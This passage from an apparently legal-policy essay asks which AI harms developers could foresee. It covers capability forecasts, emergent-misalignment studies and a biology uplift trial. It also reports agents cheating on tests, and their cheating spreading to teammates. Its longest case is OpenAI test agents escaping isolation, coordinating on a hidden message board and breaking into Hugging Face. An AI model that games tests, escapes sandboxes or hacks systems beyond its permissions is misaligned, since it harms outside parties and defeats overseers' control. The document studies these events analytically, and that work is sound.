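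Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that we can learn almost nothing from the method about whether AI will automate most work, because the tasks are artificial and the human sample is small and biased. Those are good reasons to distrust the number of hours but weaker reasons to distrust the trend, since a flaw that affects all the models equally would leave the doubling time much the same. Kwa and colleagues say they are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon.

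### The gap between tests and real work

Data from inside the companies allow a rough check on the hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents' 50% horizon on this work was therefore something like two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. That is close to what one would expect from the difference between newcomers and experienced staff.

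The agents' success rate also depended on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, applies a stricter standard of 80% success to the same problem. By that standard, agents could handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. Naam's estimates from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam concludes that forecasts built on such scores are badly misleading about real work.

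Part of the explanation is probably how developers train models. After pretraining, they use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in these two fields, and warned that progress in other skills might not have sped up as much. METR's November tests fit this pattern. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

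This gives developers some idea of where to expect the next surprise. Hacking is easy to check, because it is clear whether an attack got into the target system. A developer should therefore expect hacking ability to improve faster than, for example, skill at planning a long laboratory project, where results may take months and experts may disagree about whether the project succeeded.

### How well experts have forecast AI progress

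Forecasters have often underestimated progress on problems with checkable answers. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of how models would do on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecast for June 2022 was about 13%, and the actual score was about 50%. In July 2025 a model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical AI specialist had expected this in 2030, and the typical superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of prediction in other fields, had expected it in 2035.

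Some more recent forecasts were also too low. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR then studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That estimate includes every cause of the acceleration, although METR attributes most of it to AI. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the acceleration to higher spending. Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out.

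The *AI 2027* scenario, which Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, is harder to score because it was much too fast on one measure and slightly too slow on another. In its fast version, AI agents would by now be doing software tasks that take people months. METR's 27 hours is far short of that, and Naam calculates that the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100. But thezvi describes the measured speed-up of AI research as several months ahead of the scenario's timetable. Kokotajlo now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, to come in 2027 "after all".

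A developer accused of failing to foresee an ability could cite some of these forecasts in its defence. The MATH forecast, for example, is evidence that well-informed people can be wrong by a wide margin within a year. But most of the forecasters worked from public results, while a developer has unreleased models, knows how much computation it plans to use on its next model, and can test that model during training. A court would therefore set the standard too low if it judged the developer by what outsiders expected.

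### Was Claude Mythos a leap?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* summarises Anthropic's view that the model was a significant leap and could knock out software that power plants, banks and armed forces depend on. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined a project to fix the weaknesses the model had found. The chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary called bank leaders to an urgent meeting.

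Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, did not find Mythos especially surprising. In his view it was "right about on trend" for its size and computing power, and people had for years forecast expert-level hacking. America's AI Action Plan, which Ball helped write, featured the issue prominently in July 2025.

METR's measurements partly support calling Mythos a leap. If horizons had doubled every seven months from an hour in March 2025, the best model in April 2026 would have had a horizon of about 3.6 hours. Doubling every four months would have given 9.5 hours. METR put Mythos at around 16 hours, the limit of what its tasks could measure, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph. But measurements at that length are so uncertain that a true value of 9 or 10 hours would not be very surprising.

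In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus makes two objections to the alarm. First, Mythos was not far off trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Second, a 50% success rate is a low bar, and METR had no data for 95% or 99%. The second objection is a good one when the decision is whether to trust a model with a company's accounts, but it is weaker for hacking, because an attacker can often try again. If an attack requires ten steps and a model has an 80% chance of completing each one, a single attempt succeeds only 11% of the time, but ten independent attempts have a 68% chance of at least one success.

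Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no one can really settle this kind of dispute, because AI ability has no proper scale. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming wherever it starts, but nobody knows whether a rise from 130 to 135 on a capability index is as large an improvement as one from 150 to 155. So whether Mythos was a leap depends partly on the measure used.

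Both sides could also be right about different things. Suppose that general ability improves at the expected rate, and accuracy on each step of an attack rises from 90% to 95%. The chance of completing a ten-step attack then rises from 35% to 60%. For a 50-step attack, it rises from about 0.5% to 8%, a fifteenfold increase. Banks might reasonably treat that as a leap even though the trend in general ability had not changed.

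Under a foreseeability standard, Ball's best evidence is the 2025 plan, because it predates Mythos and so does not suffer from hindsight. It shows that a careful developer should have been testing for dangerous hacking ability, but not that anyone had predicted this level of ability for April 2026. Under the approach in the Edinburgh manhole case, the developer could still be liable if someone were hurt, since the kind of harm was foreseeable even if its extent was not. Anthropic did not have to rely on a forecast, however, because it knew about the ability before general release.

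### Perplexity as a shared measure

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies use pretraining loss to compare their models and to agree on when to pause. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the company's own loss figures, measured mainly on its internal code. The third column below converts each loss into the typical probability the model gave the correct token, assuming the losses use natural logarithms.

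| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Unknown |

An improvement of only seven percentage points, from 40% to 47%, separates a model that could reason usefully from one that solved open mathematical problems. Pachocki acknowledges that it was unclear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, goes further and says that nobody on Earth had predicted it, in a remark thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

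Pachocki expects more transformative abilities in the last range in the table. He writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be," and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. He therefore wants companies to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not name a first limit or a date.

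Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would stop at a measurable point because they expect something important beyond it, even though they cannot say what it is. This is an unusual use of a forecast, since a company normally identifies a danger before deciding how to guard against it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to using it as a limit is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* reports the comparison he made between the losses of OpenAI's models and their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

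| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the much more capable o3. GPT-4o had practically the same loss as o3 but was far less capable. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the public ECI correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% success. If Anthropic's version of the index works the same way, o3 could do tasks about 20 times as long as GPT-4o could. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had almost identical losses while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

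Kaplan also worries that companies would game the measure. To stay within the limit, a company could, for example, test its model on text that it predicts badly, or stop pretraining early and make up the difference with reinforcement learning. The second would be worse, because badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways its developers did not intend. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a limit on pretraining has another weakness, because companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

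Pachocki had already conceded in his article that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, that companies' figures are hard to compare, and that nobody knows how low the loss can go. He also proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, so Kaplan's table is a decisive objection only to a limit based on loss alone. Kaplan would rather combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, data on how much AI is speeding up research, outside auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a new model helps build its successor.

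Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, and many used far less. Those models would apparently fall outside California's legal definition of a frontier model, although some are among the most capable in the world.

### What a developer can say about its next model

A developer about to train a successor to its best model can be fairly confident about the direction of improvement. The new model will probably predict text better, complete longer tasks and make fewer mistakes on each step, especially where a computer can check the result.

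Dates are much less certain. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Going from 27 hours in November 2026 to 167 hours takes about 2.6 doublings. Models would get there in autumn 2027 if horizons double every four months, and around June 2028 if they double every seven. A company that planned its safeguards around the middle of the original range could be more than two years late. It would do better to prepare for the earliest date the evidence supports.

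Ord's model implies some warning time, because models succeed at a task half the time well before they do it reliably. With a seven-month doubling time, models would take about a year to go from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a given length, and about four years to go from 50% to 99%. With a four-month doubling time, these intervals would be about seven months and two years. The warning is most useful for accidents in work that needs high reliability, but misuse may be possible at lower reliability, as the hacking example shows.

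The developer can estimate how much a model will improve on a familiar test, but perhaps only to within a factor of four or five, which is how much the two time-horizon forecasts for November 2026 differed. The size of the resulting harm is even harder to estimate, because a small increase in the chance of success at each step can multiply the chance of completing a long attack.

Specific skills are the hardest to predict. A developer can forecast a skill if someone has named it, broken it into steps and tested earlier models on it, so better hacking is now plainly foreseeable. If nobody has named the skill, the developer can honestly say little more than Pachocki wrote about the next range of perplexity, which is that something important will probably appear and the company doesn't know what. Whether a court would call the resulting harm foreseeable would then depend on how broadly the court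 described the skill, as in the hospital example.

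## Predicting how a model will behave and be used

A model's ability to hack causes damage only when the model uses it in a way its developer did not intend, when a user asks the model to use it, or when the model interacts with other software or other models in a combination that nobody had tried. Capability forecasts don't cover these events, but people have made predictions about them, and some are specific enough to check.

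### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Researchers call a model misaligned when it doesn't behave as people want. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security flaw. As they expected, the model learned to write insecure code. It also wrote answers praising Nazis, claiming that AI should enslave humans, and suggesting that a user poison her husband. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while ordinary GPT-4o almost never did.

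The team found this by accident while studying whether models can describe themselves, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). This model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100. It refused to give them a napalm recipe, and gave malicious answers only when they asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored. The model might well have passed a safety test made up entirely of dangerous requests.

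Owain Evans, who directs Truthful AI, knows of no theory that predicted this result. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he describes a small survey in which the team asked people to predict the result before revealing it, and the respondents did not expect it. Asking beforehand is the right way to avoid hindsight bias, though Evans gave no figures in the interview.

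A developer who trained a model on flawed code in January 2025 had a good argument that no one could have foreseen the model becoming broadly malicious. That argument is much weaker now. Researchers at Anthropic produced the same effect in a realistic version of the company's own training, where a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then tried to sabotage safety research. Some of Anthropic's internal models trained to answer every request also turned out to be slightly misaligned, which the company had not intended.

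Foreseeing the general danger is easier than knowing which data will cause it. Evans's team trained a model to use 19th-century names for birds, and it began to behave as if it lived in the 19th century, including by expressing that era's views on women.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well such effects can be predicted before training. They wrote more than 5,000 questions, each asking whether training a particular model on particular data would significantly increase a particular failing, such as flattery or deception. Leading models that predicted the answers from a sample of the data did no better than chance. On a set where half the answers were yes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51% of the time.

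A more structured method was right 69.7% of the time. An AI auditor searched the data for corrupting patterns, and a model scored how strongly and how broadly they pushed towards bad behaviour. A simple formula then combined those scores with how often that behaviour usually appears and how often the model being predicted already showed it.

Only about 22% of the test cases went wrong. If the method is equally accurate on good and bad cases, then out of 100 training runs it would flag about 39, of which 15 would go wrong, and miss another 7 that would. A developer could use these flags to decide which data to inspect first, but not as proof that the rest is safe. The method also starts from a list of 16 known failings, so it cannot predict one that nobody has named. Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to clean real training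 data, the benefit in open-ended conversation was unclear.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the effect is highly predictable in another way. The closer a question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation, the more malicious the answers were after training (the average correlation between distance and malice was -0.73). The paper rejects the popular explanation that the model takes on a generally bad persona, while Chen and colleagues build it into their method. A court might not need to settle this disagreement, since a careful developer can use an effective warning sign even if researchers disagree about why it works.

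Some misalignment will still be very hard to find, because it appears only on topics that even a developer who knows all the research on misalignment might never think to test. Evans's team trained a model on recipes that were normal except for the seafood dishes, which contained something poisonous. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the question was about the maritime industry, it gave answers like stealing cargo from ships.

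### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model can also behave differently when it works alongside other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, meaning model sessions that could read files, write code and submit it. The agents received programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Their instructions were not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

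In most experiments the agents could also read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. What they found there made an enormous difference. These results come from several experiments on the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
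| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

A company that tested this model only in isolation would have expected about one agent in fourteen to cheat, but nearly all of them could have cheated.

Some teams cheated without a bad example to follow. When agents started with an empty record, 33% cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 cheated. Few developers would think of such a sentence as a hazard.

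Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. When the honest agents Vaid had planted stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating carried over to a new problem within a single conversation, but largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over using the first agent's notes.

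Vaid wrote down a prediction for each hypothesis before running the experiment. The general idea came from the finding in psychology that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. The agents did copy accepted cheats most often. But in one experiment most of them also copied a cheat marked as rejected, which approval cannot explain. Vaid suggests that the record also showed them a method that worked.

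The numbers do not transfer well between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Yet Vaid cites another 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid also used only programming problems with one faulty test. A developer can now foresee that cheating may spread among its agents, but has to test its own agents in groups to learn how much.

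### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

Predicting misuse requires predicting how people will behave as well as how models will. One of the most serious fears about AI is that it will help someone without training to make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this fear in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps of building a virus, using harmless materials. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the best AI models of the time and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

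Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. The trial found no statistically significant difference, but it is easy to read too much into a null result.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Their 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. There were signs of a modest benefit. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% against 55%) and got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though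 it may have had no effect.

The trial does count against a very large effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report what 77 forecasters had expected:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

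If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million.

Forecasters had underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but here they overestimated how much it would help people. Computer-based tests may have misled them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to recognise healthy cells, and participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

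The result barely changed estimates of the danger. The median forecast of the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If every such outbreak killed 100,000 people, expected deaths would fall from 300 to 200. Forecasters said their estimate would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

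A developer sued over a model from mid-2025 could fairly cite the trial as evidence that the probability of harm was low, but not as evidence that the harm was unforeseeable. The researchers ran the trial because people had already foreseen the harm. The trial also doesn't show that the risk is low for newer models, trained biologists, or people who use AI with laboratory automation. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, calls the result a "snapshot", and models have improved a great deal since.

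### Chatbots and self-harm in court

In other cases the user is vulnerable and means no harm to others. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a role-playing chatbot from the company Character.AI. Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in federal court in Florida. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead, including claims of negligence. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what the companies should have foreseen.

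The parties argue over foreseeability more explicitly in *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of a 16-year-old brought the case in a California court in August 2025, after their son's death. OpenAI argued, among other defences, that he had used ChatGPT in an unforeseeable way and had breached its terms of use. The parents allege that OpenAI's own software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. The case had not reached trial when the Florida parties settled.

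OpenAI would find it hard to argue that this kind of harm is unforeseeable in general, since a company builds software to detect talk of self-harm only if it expects some. Its better defence is that it could not have foreseen this particular death. Courts have often treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death unless the defendant should have foreseen it. If the parents prove their allegation about the flagged messages, they can point to what the company's systems had detected about this user, which is much more specific than a forecast about teenagers and chatbots.

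### How a hacking test reached Hugging Face

The clearest recent case of harm through interaction began inside OpenAI. In May and June 2026, the company was training research models it did not plan to release. In many of the tasks, agents running on these models were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the following timeline, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds the June alert, citing the company's technical report.

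| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared internal service, which becomes a message board |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
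| 4 to 8 July | The agents' activity crashes the service. Staff rebuild it and resume testing, and the agents set up a new board |
| 10 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 to 21 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, begins to stop the tests, connects them with the break-in and announces it |

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability and looking for its answers. Most of them already had the correct answer to their task, but some had read about the test online and shared that a correct answer might not be enough, so the agents kept attacking. OpenAI's own version of the test checked only for the correct answer, so the attack did not raise their scores.

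The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company published before it knew where the attack came from, reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. The agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own network.

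#### Was it a foreseeable kind of harm?

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented. That is a fair description of the details, since nobody seems to have predicted that agents doing separate tasks would build a message board, divide up the work and attack another company to get test answers they mostly didn't need.

The broader kind of harm was much easier to foresee. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers. It had switched off many of the usual safeguards for the test and put it in an isolated environment, which people do because something might get out. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers saw the incident as the first real example of a loss of control that researchers had worried about for years. Under the reasoning in the Edinburgh manhole case, the harm would still be foreseeable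 even though the message board was an unusual route to it.

OpenAI could cite the case of the asbestos-cement cover to argue that the escape was unforeseeable. It had tested the isolation, and the agents got through by combining previously unknown weaknesses in other companies' software. But the factory workers in that case thought their cover was safe, and nobody running a hacking test assumes that about the model. The argument would defend the isolation better than it would show that the escape was unforeseeable.

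#### How likely was it?

OpenAI has not published any estimate it made beforehand, but even a tiny chance per run adds up. Suppose an agent tries to break out in 1 of every 10,000 runs. The hacking test had 898 tasks, so a company that ran each one 50 times would have 44,900 runs and should expect four or five tries. A message board increases the risk because one agent's discovery becomes available to all the others.

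Some attempts were also riskier than others. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The problems came mostly from agents that kept trying tasks that may have had no legitimate solution.

The negligence formula compares this likelihood with the burden of a precaution. Applying all of ChatGPT's usual safeguards would have been a burden in one sense, because OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do without them. Monitoring the models' written reasoning would not have interfered with that measurement, and OpenAI already did this for most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

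The monitors available in early July might have caught less than estimated, because OpenAI improved its monitoring of this behaviour after the incident, using what it learned from the investigation. Even so, the effort of extending an existing monitor to a hacking test looks small compared with the possible harm.

#### When should OpenAI have known?

OpenAI could reasonably argue that this behaviour was unforeseeable on 12 May. By late May one of its teams had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access, and by 8 July there had also been an alert and a crash. A claimant would therefore focus on the decision to resume testing.

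OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. Others in the company did, so this was institutional ignorance. That is a weak defence, because courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work.

In the technical report that Axios quotes, OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a blog post published the same day, it wrote "should have", which would be more useful to someone suing for negligence.

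No court has applied these tests to the incident. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission is also investigating. Internal messages from June and early July would help a court avoid hindsight bias.

Other developers also have less excuse now for not foreseeing this kind of incident. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had described a separate escape by another unreleased model the day before. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, so a risk that was unprecedented in July was known by September.

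### Can anyone list the harms of a complex system?

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that surprises like this are normal, which is why regulation based on identified risks fails. Paz treats an AI system as part of a larger system of companies, users, markets and rules that react to one another. Their interactions can cause harm even if every part works properly. Companies also adapt to regulation, so a rule may move harm somewhere less visible instead of removing it. Paz concludes that nobody can list every harm in advance, and that better risk models will not solve the problem. The paper recommends that regulators instead map the interactions, simulate the effects of their rules, and keep revising them.

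Simple arithmetic supports Paz's point about testing. A system with 20 parts, each with two possible states, has more than a million possible combinations. Testing one combination a minute, nonstop, would take about two years. The Hugging Face attack was such a combination, in which separate agents contributed different pieces and used a service meant for installing software as a meeting place.

But one can list kinds of harm without listing every way they might happen. "A model gets into someone else's computers without permission" is a single entry, and it covers the message board along with thousands of routes that nobody has thought of. Such a list may still be useful even though Paz's argument shows that any list of routes will be incomplete, because courts in negligence cases mainly consider whether the kind of harm was foreseeable.

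Simulation can help find risks as well as design rules. Vaid's networks were in effect small simulations of an organisation, and they showed how far one cheat could spread. They could show this only because Vaid already suspected that cheating might spread and had decided how to measure it.

Paz's view is stronger when the damage builds up slowly across many organisations. Suppose ten banks use different AI models to decide on business loans. One model detects a slight weakness in a town's economy, and its bank cuts lending there. The other nine models count the cut as a bad sign, so their banks lend less too, and local firms run out of money and default on their remaining loans. Each model's forecast proves accurate, so no bank's own tests would show a fault, and no single developer could see enough of the system to know what was happening.

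## How much a developer must do to find out

What a developer can foresee depends on how hard its staff look for problems. The model that Evans's team trained on poisoned seafood recipes seemed normal until someone asked it about the maritime industry. A company that never asked about that subject could honestly have said it knew of no problem. A foreseeability standard therefore has to specify how hard the law requires developers to look.

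### The foreseeability paradox

Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that the people best placed to foresee harm from AI currently have the least reason to try.

Rane first argues that users and bystanders should not have to foresee AI failures. People predict one another by imagining what others think and want, and they do the same with anything that talks like a person, but this works badly on AI. One image classifier seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise snow, because most of its wolf photographs had snowy backgrounds. A self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian, apparently because it had not learned that people cross roads away from crossings.

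Developers can't predict a model's failures by intuition, and they can rarely explain why a model did something. But they can find many failures by experiment, because they have the model, the computers and the staff.

Rane's last premise is that developers have little incentive to test their systems. Tests cost money and delay a release in a competitive industry, and bad results are embarrassing. If the law also holds developers responsible only for foreseeable harm, a company that never ran a test might escape liability by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

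The premise about ordinary people is well supported, and the survey by Evans's team suggests that experts do not always do better. But the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish long reports, called system cards, that include analysis of how their models could go wrong, so Rane overstates the lack of incentive in writing that they publish none. These companies also test because customers dislike unreliable products. The incentive is probably weakest for harms to people who are not customers.

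### When ignorance is no defence

Courts partly answer the paradox with the doctrine of constructive knowledge, under which failing to inquire is no excuse. In 1973 a US appeals court held several makers of asbestos insulation liable to Clarence Borel, a worker who developed asbestosis and mesothelioma over 33 years. According to ELR's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973), the companies had neither tested their products for harmful effects nor used research that had been public for more than 30 years. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) quotes an influential summary of US product law, under which a seller is "charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal".

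Wilful blindness is worse than a failure to inquire. In US law, people are wilfully blind if they believe that something is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. Courts can then treat them as if they knew it. Suppose an engineer warns that a model probably leaks medical records, and a manager cancels the test to avoid having a result on file. The company could be responsible even under a law limited to known risks, like the proposal that US senators discussed in September.

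Companies seldom leave such clear evidence, since an organisation can avoid a subject for years without anyone ordering it to. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase "strategic overlooking" in discussing the years before the Fukushima nuclear disaster.

Constructive knowledge removes most of the paradox in theory, but an injured person still has to prove what a test that nobody ran would have shown. A company that knows more than others can also come under a duty sooner. In a British case about factory workers' hearing, the Court of Appeal held clothing companies with greater than average knowledge liable from late 1983, and a company with average knowledge only from January 1988, about four years later (The National Archives, 2011).

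### What fixes the amount of inquiry

Courts usually start with what others in the industry do. When the British hearing-loss case, *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Ltd*, reached the Supreme Court, Lord Mance approved an earlier judge's account of the employer's duty. Under that account, an employer can be negligent through "an absence of initiative in seeking out knowledge", but a court should be slow to blame an employer "for not ploughing a lone furrow".

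Learned Hand, the judge behind the negligence formula, deferred less to custom. In a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios to pick up storm warnings, he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. His approach suits frontier AI better because the industry is small and its habits are new. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) finds that AI risk assessments often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions about which risks matter.

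Published standards can give a clearer answer. In the hearing case, a 1972 government code recommended a noise limit of 90 decibels. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011) reports that the Supreme Court considered this an acceptable standard for average employers during the 1970s and 1980s. The court also allowed them two years after 1988 to introduce protection, so they were not liable at common law before 1990.

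Frontier developers have no standard as simple as a decibel limit. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier AI and cover narrow systems. Kierans and colleagues consider whether courts might use the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST as a standard of care. That framework covers mapping, measuring and managing risks, but it doesn't specify how many tests are enough. The EU's code of practice is more specific. A company that followed it, including the open-ended testing it calls for, would have a fairly good defence until newer research made the code look out of date.

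The state of the art, meaning the best knowledge and methods available at the time, also matters. The California Supreme Court explained in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991) that evidence of it is relevant whenever a claim depends on what a manufacturer knew or could have known. This evidence can help either side. A developer sued over cheating that spread between agents in 2024 could reply that nobody had a good way to test for it. After Vaid's experiments, a developer that tests its agents only one at a time has a weaker excuse.

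The remaining factor is cost, which for rare behaviour is fairly easy to estimate. If a model does something harmful in a fraction $p$ of conversations, the number of test conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is about

$n = 3/p$

To have about a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 conversations, a developer would need to run 30,000 tests. At 50 cents each, they would cost $15,000, and a court could reasonably expect a large company to run them. For a behaviour that appears once in 10 million conversations, the company would need 30 million tests, costing $15 million. Under the Hand formula, whether it had to run them would depend on how bad the harm could be. Even the rarer behaviour would appear about ten times a day if the public had 100 million conversations a day with the model.

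This estimate generously assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that someone would recognise the harmful behaviour on seeing it. If either assumption is false, running more tests does not help much.

### When test results become evidence

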